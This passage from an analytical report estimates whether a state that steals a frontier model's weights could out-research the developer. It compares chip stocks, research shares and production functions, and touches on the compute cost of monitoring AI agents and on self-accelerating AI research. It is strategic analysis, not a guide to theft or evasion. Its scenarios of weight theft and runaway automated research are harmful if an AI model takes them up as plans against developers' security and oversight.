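| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Research share | 68% | 70% | 77% | 79% | 83% |

The research share is all compute except what goes to customers and monitoring. The July–September column doesn't quite add up to 100% because of rounding. Experiments change the most, rising from 5% to 35% as AI researchers become plentiful. Training runs take a smaller share because the company does its last very large pre-training run (the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text) in 2026 and then only refines the resulting model. The customer share falls because the company delays releasing its best models, which are more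 useful for speeding up its own research.

Customers still get more chips in absolute terms. Dean's company uses the equivalent of 75,000 H100s to serve them in 2024 and about 2 million at the end of 2027. Its total compute grows faster, from an average of 250,000 H100 equivalents to 15 million.

So far the forecast has done fairly well on the share and less well on the money.

- *Research share.* Dean's 68% for 2025 is above every estimate of OpenAI's share for that year, which run from 50% to 64%. His 70% for 2026 is in the middle of Anthropic's 66–73% for the first half, although he wasn't writing about Anthropic.
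- *Chips.* He expected an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI are about 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, which is consistent with that.
- *Spending.* His usage table has $12.5bn of compute spending in 2025 and $30bn in 2026. According to Epoch AI, media reports put OpenAI's cloud bill at $16bn in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50bn in 2026.
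- *Revenue.* He projected $45bn for the leading company in 2026. Anthropic took in $33.2bn in the first nine months, $17bn of it in the third quarter, so it would pass his figure even if its growth stopped.

Customers have thus been willing to pay at least as much as Dean expected, and the forecast fall in their share is still to come. The forecast ties that fall to AI systems becoming superhuman programmers in early 2027 and superhuman AI researchers in the third quarter. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is about half a year later. The July–September column, with 79%, applies to the theft of an automated researcher, whenever it happens.

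Monitoring may use more compute than Dean assumed. He estimated that checking models' work would use about 5% of the compute being checked, but The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's figure is roughly 20%, with large differences between workloads. Applying 20% to all the customer traffic and AI researchers in the 2026 column would raise monitoring from 2% to about 6% of total compute. A developer that monitored its customers' agents as closely as its own would lose a few percentage points of research share.

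### What AI agents inside the companies use today

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in September 2026 on how much of their research AI already does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It is level 4 on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At level 3, the model does large pieces of work under close direction. More than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured has reached level 5.

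The index is a prototype. Anthropic built it from internal work records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures who does the work, not how fast the research goes or how many chips the agents use. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but people still have to do the slowest ones, progress may be only a little faster.

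Anthropic discloses that about 30,000 agents were at work on its most-used internal platform at any time in August, which allows a rough estimate of their compute. If each agent writes 35 tokens a second without a break and handles 128,000 tokens of input per request, then at the speeds Epoch AI calculated for Kimi K2.6, the agents would need about 100 racks of 72 chips, or some 17,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 2% of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI thinks was at least a million H100-equivalents. Claude may need several times as much compute to run as Kimi K2.6. If it needs five times as much, the agents would use 9% of the 2025 fleet and a smaller share of the August fleet.

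OpenAI's figures also suggest a small share. By mid-August, the median member of its research staff was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. The average was therefore at least $940 a day, or about $340m a year for every thousand researchers. That is 0.7% of the $50bn OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The true cost is lower because customer prices include a profit margin. Dean's forecast for 2026 was 4%.

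But that share is growing very fast. According to an October entry in Epoch AI's collection, the coding-agent spending of OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month. Six more doublings would raise the share from 0.7% to 45% if the company's compute stayed the same, so the trend can't last long. Managers will soon have to choose between using chips for agents, experiments or customers.

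People still do a good deal of the work. OpenAI counts 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation, but someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also says its staff still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

Part of the research compute goes to safety, which a thief interested only in capability might skip. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its research and development compute for safety work, twice the 3% that Dean projected for 2026. If Anthropic uses 70% of its total compute for research, about 66% of the total goes to research other than safety. A thief that put 90% of its chips into capability research would then break even with 0.73 times Anthropic's total compute, instead of the 0.78 needed when safety work is counted.

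### Three cases for the developer's share

The cases below describe the day of the theft, before the developer reacts by cutting off customers. The break-even ratio again assumes the thief uses 90% of its compute for research.

| Case | Developer's research share | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 0.44 |
| Middle | 65% | 0.72 |
| High | 80% | 0.89 |

In the low case, the developer sells its automated researcher widely and has to earn a profit. Demand from customers' agents grows faster than its capacity, and it doesn't raise prices enough to curb that demand. Anthropic's research share would have been 40–52% in early 2026 if it had cut research compute to make a 20% operating margin. The share may have been below 50% in its third quarter, so a developer can get close to this level even without trying to make a profit.

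In the middle case, the forces raising and lowering the research share roughly cancel out. Agents multiply customers' use, but better chips and higher prices absorb most of the increase, and the developer keeps investing for a larger business next year. The spending argument gives a research share of 63–67% for a company growing three- or fourfold a year. OpenAI's share was a little lower in 2025, and Anthropic's was about the same or slightly higher in early 2026. This case is the most likely, mainly because it requires the least change from what the companies do now.

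The high case holds only if the developer values its own research above almost anything customers would pay. It keeps its best model for internal use for months, serves the public with older and cheaper ones, and uses the chips this saves for experiments. Dean's figures for the research share in the first nine months of 2027 are 77–79%. Anthropic may already have been near 80% in the first quarter of 2026, when its serving costs were still low, so a company with paying customers could reach this level. A thief would then need almost as many chips as the developer to match its research.

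## Estimating the thief's compute and research share

In the middle case for the developer, a thief breaks even with 0.72 times the developer's chips, provided it puts 90% of its own into research. Both the size of the thief's stock and the 90% need evidence. China is the natural example because it has more AI chips than any country except the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves 18% for all other countries combined. The choice of China implies nothing about its plans. Any state's research compute can be estimated the same way, by counting the chips it could reach and subtracting those that aren't running and those it would have to keep on other jobs.

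### What the leading developers have

Epoch AI estimates the compute that five American developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74m | 1.25–2.19m |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58m | 1.01–2.55m |
| Anthropic | 1.19m | 0.84–1.72m |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00m | 0.61–1.64m |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62m | 0.55–0.70m |

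The evidence is much better for some rows than for others. OpenAI published the electrical power of the data centres it rents, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that into chips. Most of SpaceXAI's chips are in two well-documented sites in Memphis. For Anthropic, the main evidence is an internal OpenAI memo that attributes 1.4 gigawatts to the company, and the roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents in one Amazon campus in Indiana. The rows for Google and Meta depend on a guess about how each parent company divides its chips between the AI lab, advertising, recommendations and, at Google, cloud customers. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, so its lab could in principle draw on far more than it was using.

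The table leaves out the chips that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers. Epoch AI thinks including them would raise each company's total by around 25%. Each company's research compute would stay the same, because all of those chips serve customers. OpenAI has 1.13 million chips for research whether its total is 1.74 million with a research share of 65% or 2.18 million with a share of 52%.

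### How many chips are in China

The newsletter ChinaTalk has published two estimates of China's chip stock, by different writers using different methods. The first, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, adds up the chips China could have obtained through every route.

| Source of chips | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 0.46m | 0.40–0.57m |
| Smuggled | 0.45m | 0.19–1.35m |
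| Made in China | 0.90m | 0.56–1.10m |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1.03m | 0.60–1.80m |
| Total | 2.8m | 1.8–4.8m |

A thief could make little use of the compute in the last row. The largest part of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia, where a data centre's owner could cut off its tenant, and a state that ran stolen weights there would leave evidence in another country. ChinaTalk's other reason, that communication delays rule out large training runs on distant chips, is less convincing because chips in the same building can train a model together wherever their user is. Buying chips abroad has also become harder. According to Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an investor's analysis, American export rules have required a licence for any Chinese-owned buyer, wherever it is located, since May 31, 2026.

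Without the rented chips, the count is 1.8 million. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is higher than ChinaTalk's, at 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), and using it instead raises the count to 2.0 million. Epoch AI describes the smuggled chips as roughly a third of China's total, which also implies about 2 million.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk took its numbers for legal purchases and for Huawei's chips from Epoch AI. Discussions of Chinese AI often cite a separate figure of 1,882 exaflops (1,882 billion billion calculations a second), which China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* repeats. That is equal to about 1.9 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, but only half as many if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast.

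ChinaTalk's second estimate starts from what the chips do. *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* works as follows:

1. All the inference in China, from chatbots to video surveillance, would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock.
2. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so this takes 431,000 installed chips.
3. Training takes another 128,000, which makes about 558,000.
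4. Only about 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, since others are in transit, being installed or in reserve. Dividing by 20% gives 2.8 million.

This matches the first estimate almost exactly, but the answer depends largely on the last step, the assumed share of chips that are working. If 10% are working, the total is 5.6 million, and if 30% are, it is 1.9 million. The 558,000 figure is more useful. It is the minimum number of chips China needs to do the work that people can see it doing, and it also shows how much of the country's compute has other users, which matters for the thief's research share.

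The American and Chinese figures need one more correction to be comparable, because Epoch AI's American figures count chips in use, while the Chinese figures count chips purchased. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if chips take three months to install, and 12 million if they take six. At the three-month rate of about 80%, 1.6 million of China's 2.0 million purchased chips would be running, or 0.92 times OpenAI's total. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites a similar estimate, reached by a different route, that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

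A change in American policy could quickly make this count out of date. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States let China buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the purchase would raise China's stock from the equivalent of 2 million H100s to 5 million. ChinaTalk left pending H200 orders out of its count because regulators had not settled them.

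### Who controls the Chinese chips

No Chinese company appears to have a fleet anywhere near the size of OpenAI's. The best-known figure is for DeepSeek, which develops a widely used family of open models. *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, according to minutes leaked in July 2026 of a meeting between founder Liang Wenfeng and investors, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. That is about 1% of OpenAI's total.

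DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. But Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company suspended its next funding round days after the remarks went viral, which makes the minutes more likely to be genuine.

Other companies have revealed individual clusters. The delivery company Meituan trained a model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, infers from the chips' limited memory that they were probably Huawei's Ascend 910B or something similar. If so, the cluster was equivalent to about 17,000 H100s. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

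ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have more compute than DeepSeek, since Liang reportedly said that Huawei sold the big internet companies more of its newest chips than the 16,000 it allotted to him. But Epoch AI's count of the leading developers does not yet cover Chinese ones. Adding up company figures would also count some chips twice, because smaller developers rent from the larger ones' clouds. MiniMax, for example, does all its research on rented chips.

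A national project would therefore have to take over chips from many private companies. With only the Horinger site, it would have 5% of OpenAI's compute, which would be far too little even if it all went to research. China could plausibly force companies to hand over their chips, but nobody has seen it do so on this scale, and the companies would lose the businesses that paid for them. Counting all of the country's chips as the thief's assumes that the state can and will take them.

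### Testing "nearly all" against company accounts

The closest evidence on how a Chinese developer divides its compute comes from two companies that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their costs. MiniMax, whose products include video generation, spent $142m on research compute and $38m on inference in the first nine months of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research share of 79%. Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, spent $183m on research compute and $9m on inference in the first half of the year, a share of 95%. Z.ai's share may be slightly too low, because its research spending covers only fees to outside suppliers and leaves out work on its own machines.

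These shares are weak evidence that a thief would use nearly all its chips for research, because both companies had few customers to serve. MiniMax's revenue was $53m in those nine months, and Z.ai's was $27m in its half-year. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for chip rental, MiniMax's whole compute bill would have rented 9,000 to 18,000 chips, less than 1% of the Chinese stock. A state that took over the rest would also take over the work those chips already do.

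MiniMax's research share appears to have fallen later, as its customer business grew. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $116.6m and gross profit of $20.8m, so supplying customers cost $95.8m, 3.6 times as much as in the same period a year earlier. Research and development cost about $297m, including pay. If the cost of supplying customers was nearly all compute, the research share was at most 76%, and excluding pay would lower it further.

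### Developers with more users

DeepSeek is a better test, because it has many users but unusually little interest in serving them. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports from the leaked minutes that the company intends to devote the vast majority of its resources to advancing its models. It considered closing its consumer products in 2025, but kept them because its users were loyal.

Cunningham's figures suggest that DeepSeek has roughly 55% to 91% of its compute left for research. Its paying customers use about 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The 16,000 Huawei chips allotted to the company could process 11 to 17 trillion a day if they mostly ran its smaller model, V4 Flash, so serving would take 18% to 91% of them. Liang reportedly equated these chips with about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series chips, each with about 2.5 times the calculating power of an H100. That is equivalent to about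 10,000 H100s, or half of DeepSeek's 20,000, so serving would take about 9% to 45% of its total compute. Cunningham's estimate of demand leaves out DeepSeek's free chatbot, which would lower both ends of the research range. Both would be higher if the 20,000 doesn't include the Huawei chips.

In Momentum Asia's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), an unofficial translation, Liang says the first aim of each new model is to help DeepSeek build the next one, but the company still needs revenue from businesses to survive because "the government won't give me a single cent". A state project wouldn't need that revenue, so it could choose a higher research share than even a research-minded company.

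On the other hand, the share of DeepSeek's own compute that serves customers understates how much Chinese compute goes to serving its models. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so other Chinese companies serve its models on their own chips. A state that counted those chips as its own would have to stop that service or keep using the chips for it.

ByteDance and Alibaba do not publish figures showing how they divide compute between customers and research. They run recommendation systems, cloud services and popular chatbots on the same kinds of chip, so their accounts would be as hard to interpret as Google's. It is easier to estimate how China as a whole uses its chips.

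### What a state would keep running

ChinaTalk's demand estimate breaks down the 237,000 chips used for inference in China by type of use. About 300 million casual chatbot users, each asking a few short questions a day, take only about 1,000 H100-equivalents, so a state would gain almost nothing by cutting them off. Businesses that buy access to models take far more, about 50,000. Recommendation systems in shopping and video apps take about 30,000, and surveillance, military and industrial systems about 45,000. ChinaTalk is least confident in the last figure because there is almost no public information about military use.

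At the level of use around the end of 2025, a state that kept only its recommendation, surveillance, military and industrial systems would need 75,000 busy chips, or about 136,000 installed. That is 9% of the 1.6 million running in the country. Keeping every existing use would take 431,000 installed chips, or 27%. If domestic use then grew twice as fast as the stock of chips, keeping all of it would take 54%.

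The thief would also have new uses for its compute, such as the cyber operations and help for domestic industry that Lohn suggested. Cyber operations and spying would probably need little. As many agents as Anthropic had at work on its main internal platform in August would take between 1% and 5% of China's running stock, depending on how much compute the model needs. Industrial use could need far more. A state that let its factories, banks and software companies use the best model in the country would have to divide its compute between customers and research, as developers do.

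#### Chips that don't work together

China's chips come from Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and about ten smaller makers. Cunningham notes that they use different software, number formats and connections, so they can't form one tightly linked cluster for training a single model. They can still run separate jobs, such as small experiments, tests and inference. The mix of chips therefore limits the size of the thief's largest training runs but reduces its research share only a little, since most of the chips can be used for some kind of research.

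Smuggled chips are also risky to use in big clusters, because Nvidia won't repair them. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

#### Chips that suit some research better than others

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) bases H100-equivalents on 8-bit computing speed alone, but two Chinese holdings perform much better or worse in practice than this measure suggests.

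Counting in H100-equivalents overstates how useful Huawei's chips are for large-scale training. On paper, about three of its Ascend 910C chips match one of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, which is close to their ratio in H100-equivalents. For inference, it takes three to five Ascend chips to match one Blackwell. For large training runs, it takes eight to ten in Cunningham's model, because the chips must constantly exchange results and the whole cluster waits when one fails. On that estimate, H100-equivalents overstate the training performance of Huawei's chips about threefold. Counting them at a third of their nominal value would cut China's running stock from 1.6 million to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

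The totals understate how useful Nvidia's H20 is for running models. Nvidia designed the chip for China to comply with export rules, giving it about 15% of the H200's calculating power but fast memory. ChinaTalk thinks it is arguably better than an H100 for running models. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count for only 0.22 million in the totals. If each counted as one H100, the stock for running models would be about 2.6 million.

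Research involves both training and inference. Running automated researchers is inference, and so is most of modern reinforcement learning, because the model spends most of the time generating attempts. A thief could use its H20s for those jobs and keep its best Nvidia chips for training. The 1.6 million figure is between the two extremes and is fair for a mixture.

A very large stolen model would be harder to run. Liang reportedly said that the largest models now have about 800 billion active parameters (the weights a model uses for each token), while the most advanced Chinese models have tens of billions. Nobody has confirmed the 800 billion figure. At one byte per weight, such a model needs at least 800 gigabytes of memory, not counting memory for the text it is processing. A server with eight Ascend 910B chips has 512 gigabytes, and one with eight of Nvidia's H800 chips has 640. The thief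 would have to spread each copy over several servers. Connections between servers are slower than those inside one, which would delay every token.

Huawei's newer systems, which link 384 chips into one machine, avoid the problem, but the thief has a limited number of these systems. The thief could also train a smaller model on the stolen model's answers and run it on the older chips, though the smaller model would probably be less capable.

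### What the theft saves

The thief saves all the compute used to develop the model it steals, not only the compute for the final training run. This is a large saving for a state short of chips.

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's new 950-generation chips, available for much of a year, could support the development of a model like Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters. If compute rises in proportion to active parameters, a model with 800 billion would take 380,000 to 770,000 of these chips for the same period. When ChinaTalk counted, China had acquired about 1.25 million chips of the previous generation, the Ascend 910. According to the minutes, DeepSeek could not have afforded to train such a model even if it had spent its entire first funding round of more than $7bn.

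The stolen model might also save work on training data. Liang reportedly told investors that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, and that high-quality labelling was the company's main gap with the American leaders in post-training. A stronger model could write or check much of that data. Chinese developers already get some of this benefit without stealing weights. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models.

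A thief who stole a model's weights would still have to run the experiments needed to develop the next model. The weights result from the developer's research, but they contain no record of which methods failed, and the thief would need the training code and data to repeat the ones that worked.

The thief might even need more experiments after the theft than before. A company that is behind can copy what works for the leaders and skip much of the search, although Denain and Wu found only weak evidence of this in the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai. A thief that has caught up has fewer companies to copy. The saving from the theft improves the thief's position on the day it happens but doesn't add to its research compute afterwards, so it doesn't belong in the break-even calculation.

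### Three cases for the thief

The thief's research share depends on which uses of compute it keeps. The percentages are shares of the 1.6 million chips running in China, and the amounts set aside for new uses are rough estimates.

| Use of the chips | Low share | Middle share | High share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing domestic uses | 54% | 27% | 9% |
| New military, intelligence and economic uses of the stolen model | 10% | 5% | 1% |
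| Left for research | 36% | 68% | 90% |

A state reaches 90% only if it closes most commercial AI services and uses the stolen model almost entirely for research. The middle case is more likely, at least at first, because the state leaves existing services running and asks companies to give up only their remaining chips. In the low case, the state wants the stolen model as much for its economy as for research.

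The low case for the total adds the bottom ends of the ranges for legal, smuggled and Chinese-made chips, and the high case adds the top ends. Both cases use Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips and subtract a fifth of the sum for chips not yet running. The true total is probably well inside these limits, because all three sources are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges at once.

| Case | Chips running in China | As a fraction of OpenAI's | Research share | Research compute |
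|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.0m | 0.57 | 35% | 0.35m |
| Middle | 1.6m | 0.92 | 70% | 1.1m |
| High | 2.6m | 1.5 | 90% | 2.3m |

At a research share of 65%, OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025 and Anthropic had about 0.8 million. The middle thief has the same research compute as OpenAI and about 1.4 times as much as Anthropic. The low thief has less than half as much as either company, and the high thief has about twice as much as OpenAI. The size of the thief's chip stock matters at least as much as its research share here, because the middle thief matches OpenAI mainly by taking over nearly every AI chip in a large country, and its research share is only slightly higher than OpenAI's.

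The date of the estimate also favours the thief. The leading developers' compute was still growing fast at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* shows that Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute has been falling.

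## From research compute to research speed: can the smaller holder overtake?

A thief that uses 90% of its compute for research has an allocation gap of 1.36 against a developer that keeps 66% for research, the lower bound for Anthropic in early 2026. The thief can match that developer's research compute with 73% as much total compute. Against a developer that keeps 50%, as OpenAI may have done in 2025, the gap is 1.8 and the thief needs 56% as much.

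A thief with much less compute than the developer has almost no chance of leading. If it has 30% as much compute and uses 90% of that for research, its research compute equals 27% of the developer's total. It leads only if the developer uses less than 27% of its own compute for research, and no published estimate for OpenAI or Anthropic is close to that.

### Where China's chips would put a thief

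Each cell in the table gives the break-even ratio for one pair of research shares, followed by the lowest of three estimates of China's running chips that reaches it. The estimates are 0.57 (low), 0.92 (middle) and 1.5 (high) times OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025.

| Developer's research share | Thief's share 35% | Thief's share 70% | Thief's share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.14 (high) | 0.57 (low, barely) | 0.44 (low) |
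| 50% | 1.43 (high, barely) | 0.71 (middle) | 0.56 (low, barely) |
| 66% | 1.89 (none) | 0.94 (high) | 0.73 (middle) |
| 80% | 2.29 (none) | 1.14 (high) | 0.89 (middle, barely) |

The most likely research shares, 66% for the developer and 70% for the thief, give almost a tie. The thief would need 0.94 times the developer's chip stock to match its research compute, and the middle estimate is 0.92, a difference much smaller than the error in either number. A state that put 90% of its compute into research would lead OpenAI at the middle estimate of its stock. If the share were 35%, in every row it would need more chips than OpenAI has.

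The highest estimates of the chip stock and of the thief's research share are each 2.6 times the lowest, while estimates of the developer's share vary only twofold. Better information about the thief would therefore narrow the answer more than better information about the developer.

The whole table also assumes that the state can take over nearly every AI chip in the country.

### From compute to speed

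Twice the research compute doesn't make research twice as fast. Economists describe such relationships with a production function, an equation that links inputs to output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one for AI research that has this form, leaving out a constant:

rate of progress = A^φ × F(experiments, labour)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms. F combines two inputs, experiments and labour, into one quantity of research effort. Labour is the thinking that produces ideas and designs the experiments to test them. Once AI does the research, copies of a model supply the labour, so both inputs compete for the same chips.

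The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next step. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find. The exponent λ describes how much parallel work speeds up research. Doubling the effort doubles the speed if λ is 1, but gives a smaller increase if λ is below 1, because some of the extra work duplicates other work or has to wait for it.

F has constant returns to scale, which means that twice the experiments and twice the labour make twice the effort. A thief with 1.36 times the developer's research compute, divided between the two inputs in the same way, therefore has 1.36 times the effort. Suppose λ is 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration. Then:

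- A gap of 1.36 makes the thief 1.36^0.6, or about 1.2, times as fast.
- A gap of 1.8 makes it 1.8^0.6, or about 1.4, times as fast.

Both results assume that the thief has as many chips in total as the developer. If it has 0.92 times as many and uses 90% of them for research, compared with the developer's 66%, it has 1.25 times the developer's research compute and works 1.14 times as fast. Diminishing returns also shrink a deficit, so a thief with 72% of the developer's research compute would work at 82% of its speed.

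Nobody has measured λ for automated research, and past progress can't settle it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that research effort at the leading developers and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. That implies λ ÷ (1 − φ) is about 1, which fits a λ of 0.6 if φ is 0.4, or a λ of 1 if φ is 0. Even the ratio is uncertain, since some of the estimates collected in the paper put algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year.

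That ratio does show how much a lasting advantage would help. If both sides' effort kept growing at the same rate, a thief that always did 1.36 times as much research as the developer would end up with algorithms about 1.36 times as efficient as the developer's. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that is a lead of between three and four months. The lead would be larger if better AI began to speed up its own improvement without extra chips or people.

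### Limits to parallel research

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives two reasons why λ is below 1. Some computations in an experiment can't start until others finish, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any single one. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work, which would be harder for a million AI researchers than for a hundred.

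Trammell thinks that a fixed λ still overstates how much extra effort can speed up research, because it implies that enough effort could make research arbitrarily fast. The post gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. At any moment, a company can usefully do only a limited amount of research in parallel. Better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise that limit over time.

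What happens after AI automates research depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the growth in effort, the standard models are right and progress may explode. If it rises more slowly, the explosion comes later, and if it rises more slowly still, progress speeds up once, followed by steady growth. Nobody knows which is true. Trammell suggests testing this by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more cheaply, and watching for when extra agents stop helping.

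A low ceiling would hurt a thief that has more research compute than its victim. Once both sides reached the ceiling, the thief's extra compute would add nothing, and it would progress at the developer's speed without closing the gap. A low ceiling would help a thief with less research compute, because it would fall behind more slowly. The developer might still have an edge that a chip count doesn't show, because newer chips run each step of an experiment faster.

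### Can AI labour replace experiments?

Stolen weights give a thief AI researchers but no experiments. If both sides run the same model on similar chips and divide the chips in the same way, however, they have labour and experiments in the same proportion, so their relative speed depends only on their research compute and λ. Whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments therefore matters less to the comparison of speeds than it might seem.

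The answer does determine how much a newer model speeds up the developer's research, and therefore how far ahead the developer can get before the thief catches up. It also determines whether the thief's unusual mixture of chips is a handicap.

#### Evidence from what companies bought

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, plenty of labour can make up for few experiments. Below 1, the scarcer input limits progress, and at 0 the two inputs are useful only in a fixed proportion.

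Whitfill and Wu estimated this number for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 company-years of data between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that a company trying to get the most research for its money buys more compute per researcher when pay rises relative to the price of compute. The size of that response shows how well compute replaces researchers. Their estimate was 2.58, which means the two replace each other easily.

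That estimate treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year. But leading models have grown, so a near-full-scale experiment now needs far more compute than it did in 2016. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments each company could run, instead of its raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A value of 0 would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

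The data are too weak to choose between the two. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites. The data on research compute are the weakest. Based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Epoch AI later found that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year. The two sources may define training differently, but their figures are very far apart. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio of research to training compute holds the number of full-scale experiments constant.

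In their model, if the elasticity is above 1, an AI that can replace human researchers could set off explosive progress as long as φ + λ is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, progress explodes only if φ alone is above 1. In that case, human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI, which the two economists find implausible.

#### The argument over a ceiling

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that its author calls rough, calculates how fast progress could become if a company had unlimited AI labour and a fixed stock of chips. It uses the formula

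speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution. A ρ of 0 corresponds to an elasticity of 1, and negative values mean that the two inputs hold each other back. Unlimited labour then raises speed only to a ceiling. At ρ = −0.4, a value that economists have estimated for American manufacturing, the ceiling is about 6 times today's pace. At −0.2 it is 32 times, and at 0 there is none.

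The author thinks the manufacturing figures are a poor guide. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to machinery varied about twofold, while automation would multiply research labour many thousands of times. They measure the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers cited in the note, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best. A company can also reduce the compute each experiment needs by improving its algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* similarly argues that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently.

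Forethought disagrees with Whitfill and Wu most directly about full-scale experiments. If those are essential, labour can't do much without more chips. Forethought answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of chips, so the number of full-scale experiments anyone can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is a good reason to doubt the lower estimate, but it doesn't show that labour could grow a thousandfold without running into a limit, because nothing like that has happened yet.

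In the note, the author's best guess is a ρ between −0.2 and 0. Where ρ falls in that range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The author gives a 10–40% chance that AI could multiply effective training compute (chips times the efficiency of the algorithms) by 100,000 in less than a year without new hardware.

#### A threshold for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI would keep speeding up its own improvement with no extra chips or people. They multiply three quantities and check whether the product is above 1:

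1. How much algorithms improve for each 1% of extra research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They put this at about 1.
2. How much a better model raises research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for this one.
3. How much better algorithms raise a model's capability. They put this at about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores.

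The product is above 1 if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the product would be above 1 for Anthropic if the newer model made its research more than about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. The researchers think this is probably too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% a point, compounded, which is below the threshold. They expect the figure to rise as models improve. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so an estimate based on the past two years may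 already be out of date.

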